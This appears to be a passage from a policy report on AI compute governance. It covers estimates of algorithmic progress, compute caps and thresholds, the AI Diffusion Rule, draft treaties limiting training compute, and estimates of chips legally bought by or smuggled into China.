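The most familiar figure, about threefold a year, comes from a statistical model that Anson Ho and others published in 2024. It covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. The researchers then compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta had used the same methods throughout each generation, so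 the comparison showed how much ability extra compute adds when methods stay constant. The researchers attributed the rest of the best models' gains over time to better methods. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but the separate estimates from the three generations are about 5, 4 and 20.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applies the plotting method to models from 2023 to 2025. It estimates algorithmic progress at 16-fold a year for the typical ability level and about 60-fold as a weighted average. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four lower estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. One of the four is based on the falling price of running open-weight models, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed.

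| What researchers measured | g per year | Time to make up a tenfold shortage (c = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 | about 26 years |
| Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Price of running open-weight models | 3.2 | 2 years |
| Training compute, 38 tests combined | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Catch-up by later models, typical ability level | 16 | 10 months |
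| Catch-up by later models, weighted average | 60 | 7 months |

Estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. MIRI distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Latecomers know the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A developer under export controls is usually a latecomer, so the delay formula should use the catch-up rate.

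It is also the shakiest estimate. The data behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* give anything from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, depending on the ability level chosen. One reader objected that this spread alone makes the method unreliable, and that developers increasingly tune models to the tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also shift compute from training to use, which a count of training compute misses. The reply was that the low end of the results still mostly exceeded threefold. Overall, MIRI expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

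Every estimate relies on thin data, because developers often don't disclose training compute and most tests become too easy within a couple of years. The estimates also depend on which ability level is chosen as the target. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early models could reach it by using more compute, while a hard target makes methods look responsible for almost all of the progress. The 2024 model also wrongly treated all developers as having equally good software at any given date. A critic calculated that correcting this might reduce the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

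The most important dispute for export controls is whether g depends on how much compute an actor already has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute for the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less, and extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives more than 20,000 times less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that, in small trials, the second kind brought little benefit or even made models worse.

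If this is right, an actor with very little compute gets a much lower g than the frontier laboratories do, and denial delays it for longer than the usual figures imply. This effect produces the 26 years in the table. That number does not apply to China's leading developers, because DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than enough to benefit from the large-scale innovations. The scaling result also rests on experiments no larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the most striking figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

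An Epoch AI author suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data, and guesses that g is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If g is 10, a tenfold shortage of compute delays an actor by about a year. For a well-funded developer that already trains large models, a delay of seven months to two years seems a fair range, and less if its compute is growing.

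### Why a fixed cap wears out

The same arithmetic applies to a compute cap. If g = 3, a training run at the cap after three years is equivalent to one with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much compute at the start, even if nobody breaks or amends the rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. Hardware price-performance also improves by about 1.3 times a year, which doesn't loosen a cap in FLOP but would loosen a spending cap by a total of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 times a year, or 59 times in three years.

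A cluster at the rental limit of 12 million TPP would need a little over two years to repeat GPT-4's training with the original methods. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and at g = 3, matching its performance would have taken about 1/58 of the original compute by the time the limit took effect. The cluster could do that much training in about two weeks.

If g = 3, a regulator would have to cut the cap to a third of its level every year to hold capability constant. After three years, a cap of 12 million TPP would fall to about 444,000, or 28 H100s. The cap would then apply to ordinary businesses and university departments, and the regulator would have to inspect server rooms instead of a few hundred large data centres.

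A constant cap can still keep an actor well behind the frontier, because the leaders' compute grows too. Whether that is enough depends on the danger. Between rival militaries, the gap in capability may matter most. For a pathogen, only the absolute level of capability matters, and a constant cap merely delays an actor from reaching the dangerous level.

### What the formula leaves out

Running a model takes compute, as training does. An actor with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of a finished model, so a shortage still limits that actor after the training lag has closed. This matters a lot for uses that need scale, such as searching millions of programs for flaws, but hardly at all for someone who needs one good answer.

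Developers also need compute for the experiments that produce better methods, so a control may reduce g itself. Economists study this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Tadepalli cites two estimates for research compute and researchers. If all research compute counts, the elasticity is about 2.6, so a laboratory short of chips could largely compensate with more staff. If only experiments at frontier scale count, it is about zero, and extra staff are no substitute. Both estimates come from the same study, and very little is known about how well staff can replace compute.

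Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can shorten the delay. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of the compute. Once a leader sells access to a model, the relevant R for a competitor that can copy its answers may be far smaller than chip counts suggest. Published weights remove the need to train at all, and as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

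The formula is no use for narrow models either. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, a protein-structure program, at about 10²⁰ FLOP. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s, the rental limit, could do that in about six minutes. Tools of this type could help design biological weapons, and no plausible limit on chips would delay them.

Some obstacles can't be overcome with more money or a few more years of growth. China cannot buy an EUV machine at any price while the Dutch government refuses to allow the sale, so its compute growth may stall rather than continue smoothly. Good training data can also run out, after which adding or removing chips makes little difference to an actor's progress. Coordinating thousands of chips in one training run also takes experienced engineers, so a newcomer may lag for reasons unrelated to export controls.

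Finally, g may not stay constant. Tadepalli models a future in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed, which is roughly the situation of an actor at its cap. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI systems take over research tasks fast enough and come to need little enough compute to run. On the central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the process going. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments, which is what a cap aims to create, stops the process first. But it shows that a fixed stock of compute might not keep capability even roughly constant.

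### Time, substitutes and dependence

Tadepalli's 2026 model is about research by AI. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, also from 2026, weighs the benefits and harms of releasing open weights, taking each country's chip policy as given. Neither models chip controls directly. Most of the debate over those controls is in policy writing, which contains three competing claims about cause and effect.

The first argument is that restricting access gives defenders time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues argue that the biggest developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and that everyone else's safety depends on what happens before it spreads. A leading model could find and help fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model designed.

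*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, describes how society would use the time a delay provides. People identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, then put the best ones in place and measure whether they work. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. A delay is therefore of little use unless defenders can finish the cycle before it ends. Ten months is probably enough to patch a widely used program, but it seems too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine.

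If this argument is right, barred actors will gain dangerous capabilities measurably later than the leaders, and defenders will fix more of the relevant weaknesses in between. Evidence of a lag would support only the first prediction. If hospitals and power companies were as exposed at the end of the ten months as at the beginning, defenders would not have used the delay.

Critics reply that denying access speeds up the development of domestic substitutes. Tech Policy Press' *The China chip strategy that is backfiring on America* identifies Huawei as the main beneficiary of the controls, because they protect it from foreign competition and have convinced Chinese firms and officials that they must become self-sufficient. In the formula, such a control raises R now but also raises c. Suppose it cuts an actor's compute tenfold but makes the annual growth factor of its supply 1.5 times what it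 would otherwise be. After about 5.7 years, the actor has more compute than it would have had without the control. The control delays the actor until then and helps it afterwards, so someone who accepts the critics' account could still favour the control if the danger is close.

If the critics are right, Chinese investment and the market share of Chinese chips should rise faster after the controls than before. Some figures are consistent with this. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export controls backfire*, Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53% in early 2025 while overall chip investment fell slightly. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that domestic products would make up 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026.

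A rising share is weak evidence by itself because China was already trying to replace foreign chips. CSIS finds the trend clearest in older, simpler chips, where Chinese capacity grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. That growth began eight years before the controls on advanced AI chips, so the controls can't have started it. They may have added to it, since Chinese buyers of simple chips have also turned to local suppliers in case of new restrictions. The critics need to show that the trend sped up after the controls began, preferably more for the restricted products.

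Supporters of chip sales argue that if the United States sells China good chips but not the best ones, Chinese firms will stay dependent on American suppliers. Yang (2025), writing for an advocacy group that wants a total ban, counters that China is pursuing self-reliance whatever Washington does, so selling it H200s gives it compute without keeping it dependent.

If the dependence argument is right, Chinese firms will buy American chips when Washington relaxes a control, and the domestic share will stall or fall. The January 2026 rule tested this. By June, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported that American regulators had approved some sales but Chinese authorities had not allowed domestic AI companies to buy. This favours Yang's premise, since companies cannot become dependent on chips their government forbids them to buy. Supporters of sales can answer that the offer came too late,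 after years of controls had taught Beijing not to rely on American chips, which may be true but is hard to test. Chinese companies' preferences seem to have changed less than their government's, since they kept renting American chips in South-East Asia, so much that BIS wrote a rule against it.

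## Compute caps, proposed and enacted

Export rules restrict sales, but legislators have also tried to regulate computing itself. So far they have mostly set thresholds, above which developers take on extra duties, and have rarely set caps, which forbid training runs above a certain size. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Frontier AI laws in California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP and, like the EU's law, do not limit the size of training runs.

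A US executive order of October 2023 set thresholds for clusters (groups of chips networked to work as one machine) as well as for training runs. Cloud companies had to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast networking. Reaching that speed on 16-bit numbers takes about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that it showed officials can run such a scheme, but points out that the American and European rules both relied on companies to report their own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

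The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticises these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. Compute correlates with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. In their scheme, a model that crosses the threshold is examined more closely, and the results inform what precautions its developer must take.

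Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler can tolerate the errors because the developer of a harmless model that crosses a threshold only has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation. A cap has no later evaluation to correct the errors, so it blocks harmless models above the line while still allowing dangerous ones below it. Hooker's objection therefore applies more strongly to caps, and Heim and Koessler's defence doesn't cover them.

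### What a cap can count

A cap can count chips held, capacity rented, chips in a single cluster, or training FLOP. Chips held in a country are the easiest to count, because officials can add up export licences, but the total doesn't show how the chips are used. Training FLOP is closest to what regulators worry about but the hardest to count, because usually only the developer's own records contain the figure. For rented capacity and clusters, someone can count the chips but still has to work out which ones belong together and who is using them.

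*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that combines a cluster limit with a training limit. The closest examples of the other two kinds of limit are American export rules.

| What the cap counts | Closest example | Limit | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
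| Chips held in a country | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | About 50,000 H100s, not counting approved companies | Ignores what the chips are used for |
| Capacity rented | US rental rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP, above which the chip seller needs a licence | A customer can rent from several unconnected providers |
| Chips in one cluster | MIRI draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Small clusters are hard to find |
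| FLOP in a training run | MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ignores compute spent running the model |

The US Commerce Department also considered rules based on cluster size in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the draft would have given quick approval to buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required medium-sized installations to accept inspections by American officials. An organisation with 200,000 or more of the chips in one country would probably have needed an agreement between governments, and would have had to invest in data centres in the United States. These were thresholds too, because larger clusters faced stricter conditions but no size was forbidden. The department withdrew the draft within weeks.

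### The AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest thing to a national compute cap is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025 and never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips without a licence in most cases. China and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the existing controls. Every country in between received a total allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its allocation, then refuse them.

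That allocation equals 49,899 H100s, consistent with the 50,000 advanced chips per country given in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could double its allocation by signing an agreement with Washington that covered export controls, energy and technology security.

The rule had large exceptions. Each buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these didn't count against the country's allocation. Shipments for making or developing chips didn't count either. The biggest exception was for "validated" companies, which had to pass a government review and meet security conditions. A validated company from a middle-tier country had its own allocation in each country where it operated, starting at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 40,000 and 320,000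 H100s). A validated company from the United States or one of the 18 allies had no fixed limit, but could put no more than 7% of its computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than 25% in all of them combined. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

The cap applied to buyers that BIS hadn't validated, not to a country's total compute, and one of its stated purposes was to encourage those buyers to apply for validation. By 2027, a single validated company could have held more than six times as many chips in a country as all the unvalidated buyers there combined, and several such companies could have operated in the same country.

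BIS set the limits for validated middle-tier companies to allow clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. The country allocation, by contrast, stayed flat for three years. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster running at 40% of peak speed could have done 10²⁶ FLOP of training, the level at which the same rule began to control a model's weights, in about two months. The cap would have been loose at first, but would have kept a country further from the frontier each year as the leaders built larger clusters.

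The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for over 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, asked the new administration to rethink the rule. Its members stood to lose sales, but some of its objections are hard to dismiss. India and Luxembourg received the same allocation, although India has about two thousand times as many people. One large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation and shut out its competitors, so companies had a reason to apply early and ask for more than they needed. BIS had tried to prevent this by requiring a purchase order with each application and limiting most licences to a year. Those requirements would have stopped speculative applications, but probably not a cloud company with a real order for 50,000 chips from using up a country's allocation.

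Other objections were weaker. The association complained that more than twenty NATO allies were in the middle tier, but the rule's list puts 19 of NATO's 32 members there. It also feared that officials would count the same silicon several times as it moved between factories. The exception for chip production should have prevented much of that, though it did not cover repair and refurbishment.

Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that several prominent technology firms publicly criticised the rule, while other AI companies supported it. The main objection abroad was to how the rule ranked countries. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS cited diplomatic tension with partners relegated to "second-tier" status when it abandoned the rule, although BIS was by then under a new administration that opposed its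 predecessor's policy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* identifies Malaysia as one of the countries with most to lose, since it was on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. CSIS expected middle-tier countries to turn towards open-source AI, where China could become the leader.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes a BIS statement calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release announcing the change was a rule. The regulations stayed on the books, and their legal status remained unclear, until 19 November 2026,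 when the rental rule formally rescinded them, according to Holland & Knight.

The policy never took effect, so nobody knows how many countries would have reached their allocations. It is also unknown whether the policy would have produced the 12-month lag that BIS designed it for, or the turn to Chinese technology that its critics predicted.

### Draft treaties

An export rule can limit how many chips other countries get, but not how many the exporting country has. A cap on every country requires a treaty, and several researchers have drafted one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft of November 2025 is more detailed, and much stricter than any law in force.

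The proposal by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some models already in use took well over the limit to train. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twenty times the limit. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train new ones above the limit.

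Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. A cap without Heim and Koessler's second stage needs this argument from caution, and the argument depends on how bad the danger is. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt that could last decades. A ban on repeating the training of a 2023 model is hard to defend to someone who worries mainly about cybercrime.

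The cluster limit supports the training limit by requiring anyone who owns more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could use an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size to break the ban in a useful time. But the same cluster could pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days. The cluster limit therefore helps enforce the ban much more than the lower threshold, where regulators would have to rely on people to seek approval.

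Falling compute requirements would undo this arrangement. If they fell threefold a year, the five years would shrink to about ten weeks within three years. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms, not just training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also confirm that approved training runs use only methods from a permitted list, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

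The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, and each could check the other's compliance by its own means. Members would have to find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, the others could begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

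*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could stop all training above a chosen limit. Its technical measures include chips that halt after a set number of operations or work only in fixed groups. A worldwide registry would trace chips and their buyers. Legal measures include export controls and quotas that would limit how many chips are made. Each measure needs a rule, a way to enforce it and a way to verify compliance afterwards. The paper compares this to income tax, where a tax code sets the rates, employers withhold the money and auditors check the accounts.

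Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a way to keep the limit current, which the Diffusion Rule left to annual reviews. Broad tests would show when a model had matched an earlier one with less compute, and an expert panel would then lower the limit. They don't trust such tests to set the limit directly, because tests can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Their proposal is still subject to the tests' weaknesses, which they acknowledge by asking for a substantial safety margin. Much of the hardware also doesn't exist yet, and Ansari finds that the devices most needed to verify a treaty are the least developed.

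The most recent of these proposals is about how a cap ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found that none defines the point at which its purpose has been achieved. Most only describe how a dissatisfied member may leave. A cap on training compute needs to define when its purpose has been achieved, because most supporters intend to raise it once AI is safe enough.

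Each obvious way to decide when to raise the cap has a drawback. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the treaty to lapse would prepare for a burst of training the day after. A council of experts could judge the risk directly, but governments may not accept its judgement, especially if they joined for different reasons, such as fear of rogue AI or of mass unemployment. Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances and a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for later increases.

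### Whether a training cap would bind

No binding cap on training compute has ever been in effect, so the evidence for and against one consists of designs and arguments. The arguments depend on which compute counts toward the cap and who is subject to it.

Developers now improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and further training strengthens whatever led to good answers. A FLOP cap can count the compute used for this if drafted to do so. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights counted later training such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and curation of training data. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute, and a developer close to a cap would have reason to classify it as data collection.

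Drafters must also decide whether the compute count restarts at zero when someone trains an existing model further. The Diffusion Rule let a developer add 25% to the training compute of a published model, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations if that was more, before the weights came under control. The second figure is about as much compute as GPT-4's entire training took. BIS wanted to spare people who adapt open models for useful purposes, but a treaty with the same allowance would let developers add twenty times the MIRI limit to an existing model.

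A training cap also doesn't limit the compute used to run a model. A developer that may not train a larger model can let its existing one work longer on each question. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of this shift in OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models. They thought their treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. Limits on chips held, rented or clustered cover both training and use because every chip counts toward them regardless of what it computes, so they also restrict harmless uses.

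Spreading training over many sites also weakens the limits. A cluster limit applies to each site separately, so a developer can use several small sites for a run that would be forbidden at one large site, though the slower connections between them reduce training speed. A FLOP limit covers the whole run, but it can be enforced only if someone knows that the sites are working together. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres. The software is less accurate when a customer divides the training among several providers, and nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work.

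A cap also affects who holds the most compute. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would mostly have been large, vetted companies, and the Semiconductor Industry Association predicted a global oligopoly of a few cloud providers. A middle-tier country that wanted more than its allocation would often have had to host an American company's data centre. Under the MIRI draft, the owners of today's largest models would keep them while newcomers could not train comparable ones, and the US and China would initially control the council that sets the limits. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this power, but argue that an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more, in whichever company built superintelligence first. Their argument is weaker if superintelligence is unlikely to be built soon.

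Countries outside the treaty are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if China paused too. They expect the two countries to bring nearly everyone else into the treaty, and they propose using export controls on chips and chipmaking tools against those that refuse. A global training cap would therefore depend on the same kind of export controls that the United States has been applying to China.

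A lower cap is also easier for an outsider to exceed. About 325 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. They would cost about $10 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, which many governments and companies could afford. Exceeding the cap would not by itself put the outsider ahead, since the signatories would still have models trained with far more compute. To get ahead, the outsider would also need better methods, and the research restrictions would not stop it from developing them.

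Finke recommends letting treaty members withdraw at four months' notice, so that they can respond if a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to train at the cap and starts building the facilities for them. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This notice period suits a cap near the frontier, where the outsider has to build something large and visible. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the outsider could use a data centre it already has, and the signatories would have to detect the training run itself.

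## Counting the compute that reached China

How long a chip control delays China depends on how short of compute its developers are. No official source breaks down what they have, so researchers add up the chips bought legally, smuggled in, made in China and rented abroad. They mostly count in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

These totals measure the compute that arrived, not the compute denied, which also depends on what Chinese firms would have bought without controls.

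### Legal purchases

Researchers know most about legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese buyers legally obtained about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign firms, with 90% confidence that the number is between 395,000 and 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100s sold before October 2022, when Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

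The mix of chips China bought shows the effect of the controls. In the year when Nvidia could sell the H800, China bought about 116,000 of them, each worth one H100-equivalent. It then bought about 1.5 million H20s, nearly thirteen times as many chips, but these supplied only 224,000 H100-equivalents, less than twice as much compute.

These purchases also allow a rough estimate of the compute denied to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's spending on H20s at almost $18 billion and lists smuggling cases in which H100s cost about $25,000 each. At that price, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s. The October 2023 rule therefore denied China about 500,000 H100-equivalents on this spending alone. The real number is probably higher, since Chinese firms would have spent more on better chips. But the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at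 running finished models, an advantage that H100-equivalents don't measure.

Legal purchases could have grown sharply in 2026. After the January rule opened case-by-case review for the H200, one forecast put legal H200s at about 60% of the compute China would acquire that year and Huawei's chips at about 25%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. That many H200s would also exceed ChinaTalk's estimate for all four channels combined.

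That forecast now looks badly wrong. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June, in *AI and the American Dream*, that China had received no H200s as of April. Feith, a Hudson Institute fellow who wants tighter controls, suspected that Chinese resistance was as responsible as American discipline. Some officials in Beijing may have wanted developers to rely on Huawei, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells, Nvidia's next generation.

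The H200 still faced approval hurdles in Washington and weak demand from Beijing in November, according to an AFP report carried in Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions that China made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent during 2026, so some H200s may have arrived since April, though it is unclear how many.

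### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be about 3% of the world's AI compute, or roughly what Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. Epoch AI based only part of the estimate on particular cases and modelled the rest.

The cases come from indictments and press investigations, and add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them account for nearly nine tenths of the compute, and both are uncertain. In one, prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme involving servers made by the American firm Supermicro, but explicitly say only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia later located about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China,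 but the failure to locate them doesn't prove that they did. Epoch AI therefore treats the 282,000 total as neither a minimum nor a maximum.

Epoch AI estimates a total from these cases by first discounting the allegations, since some may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived. It then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks authorities and journalists have detected, using a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. This gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

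A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the discounts remove more than half of the alleged compute. The same 130,000 would imply a total of about 165,000 if the detection rate were 80%, and 1.3 million if it were 10%. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those comparisons seem reasonable, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments, but the rates are still guesses drawn from different crimes.

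Epoch AI also made an estimate based on the number of sellers in China. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of vendors by a plausible number of chips per vendor, between 204 and 12,000 a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Sales per vendor are uncertain because reporters have seen few vendors' sales records.

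The published figure averages the two estimates, which narrows the range. The narrower range would be justified if their errors were independent, but some of the same chips and news reports probably appear in both.

ChinaTalk reached a similar estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 193,500 to 1.35 million. It started from an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Epoch AI took its method of counting vendors from the same source, so the agreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The estimates also change as new information emerges. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

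Epoch AI's often-repeated claim that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute refers only to chips inside China. Including ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute lowers the share to about a fifth.

Public records reveal very little of this trade. According to Tom's Hardware, the nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched them and found purchases by Chinese institutions of only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced $13.4 million of chips through South-East Asia and India over four years. C4ADS believes its findings are almost certainly an understatement, and a single indictment alleging $2.5 billion supports that view.

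According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, the news site The Information alleged in November 2026 that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips to China, mostly H100s and H200s. Reuters could not verify this. If the claim is true, it would raise the alleged total across all cases to between about 400,000 and 520,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how many of the chips Epoch AI had already counted.

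Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched". That position became harder to defend on 30 November. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre to its own delivery to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

### The gap in the Malaysian trade records

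Customs records can reveal signs of smuggling even when no one is caught. When one country exports servers to another, both should record the trade at about the same value. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers would produce such a gap if they deceived Malaysian officials and then declared the goods honestly in China, where selling the chips is legal.

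The gap is $3.2 billion. If those servers held as much compute per dollar as the ones in the Supermicro case, the gap amounts to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. That fits the estimate reasonably well, since this is only one route among several, but it can't confirm the estimate.

Customs categories in trade records are broad, so a "server" may contain no AI chips. Two countries' records of the same shipment can also differ without either being falsified. The importer may list the country where a machine was made, while the exporter lists the port it was sent to next, such as Hong Kong or Singapore. Epoch AI therefore says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

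Trade records for Malaysia are even harder to interpret. A Tom's Hardware article, *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier. Malaysia was building large data centres at the time, so the surge doesn't show how much of the hardware later left the country.

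### Chips made in China

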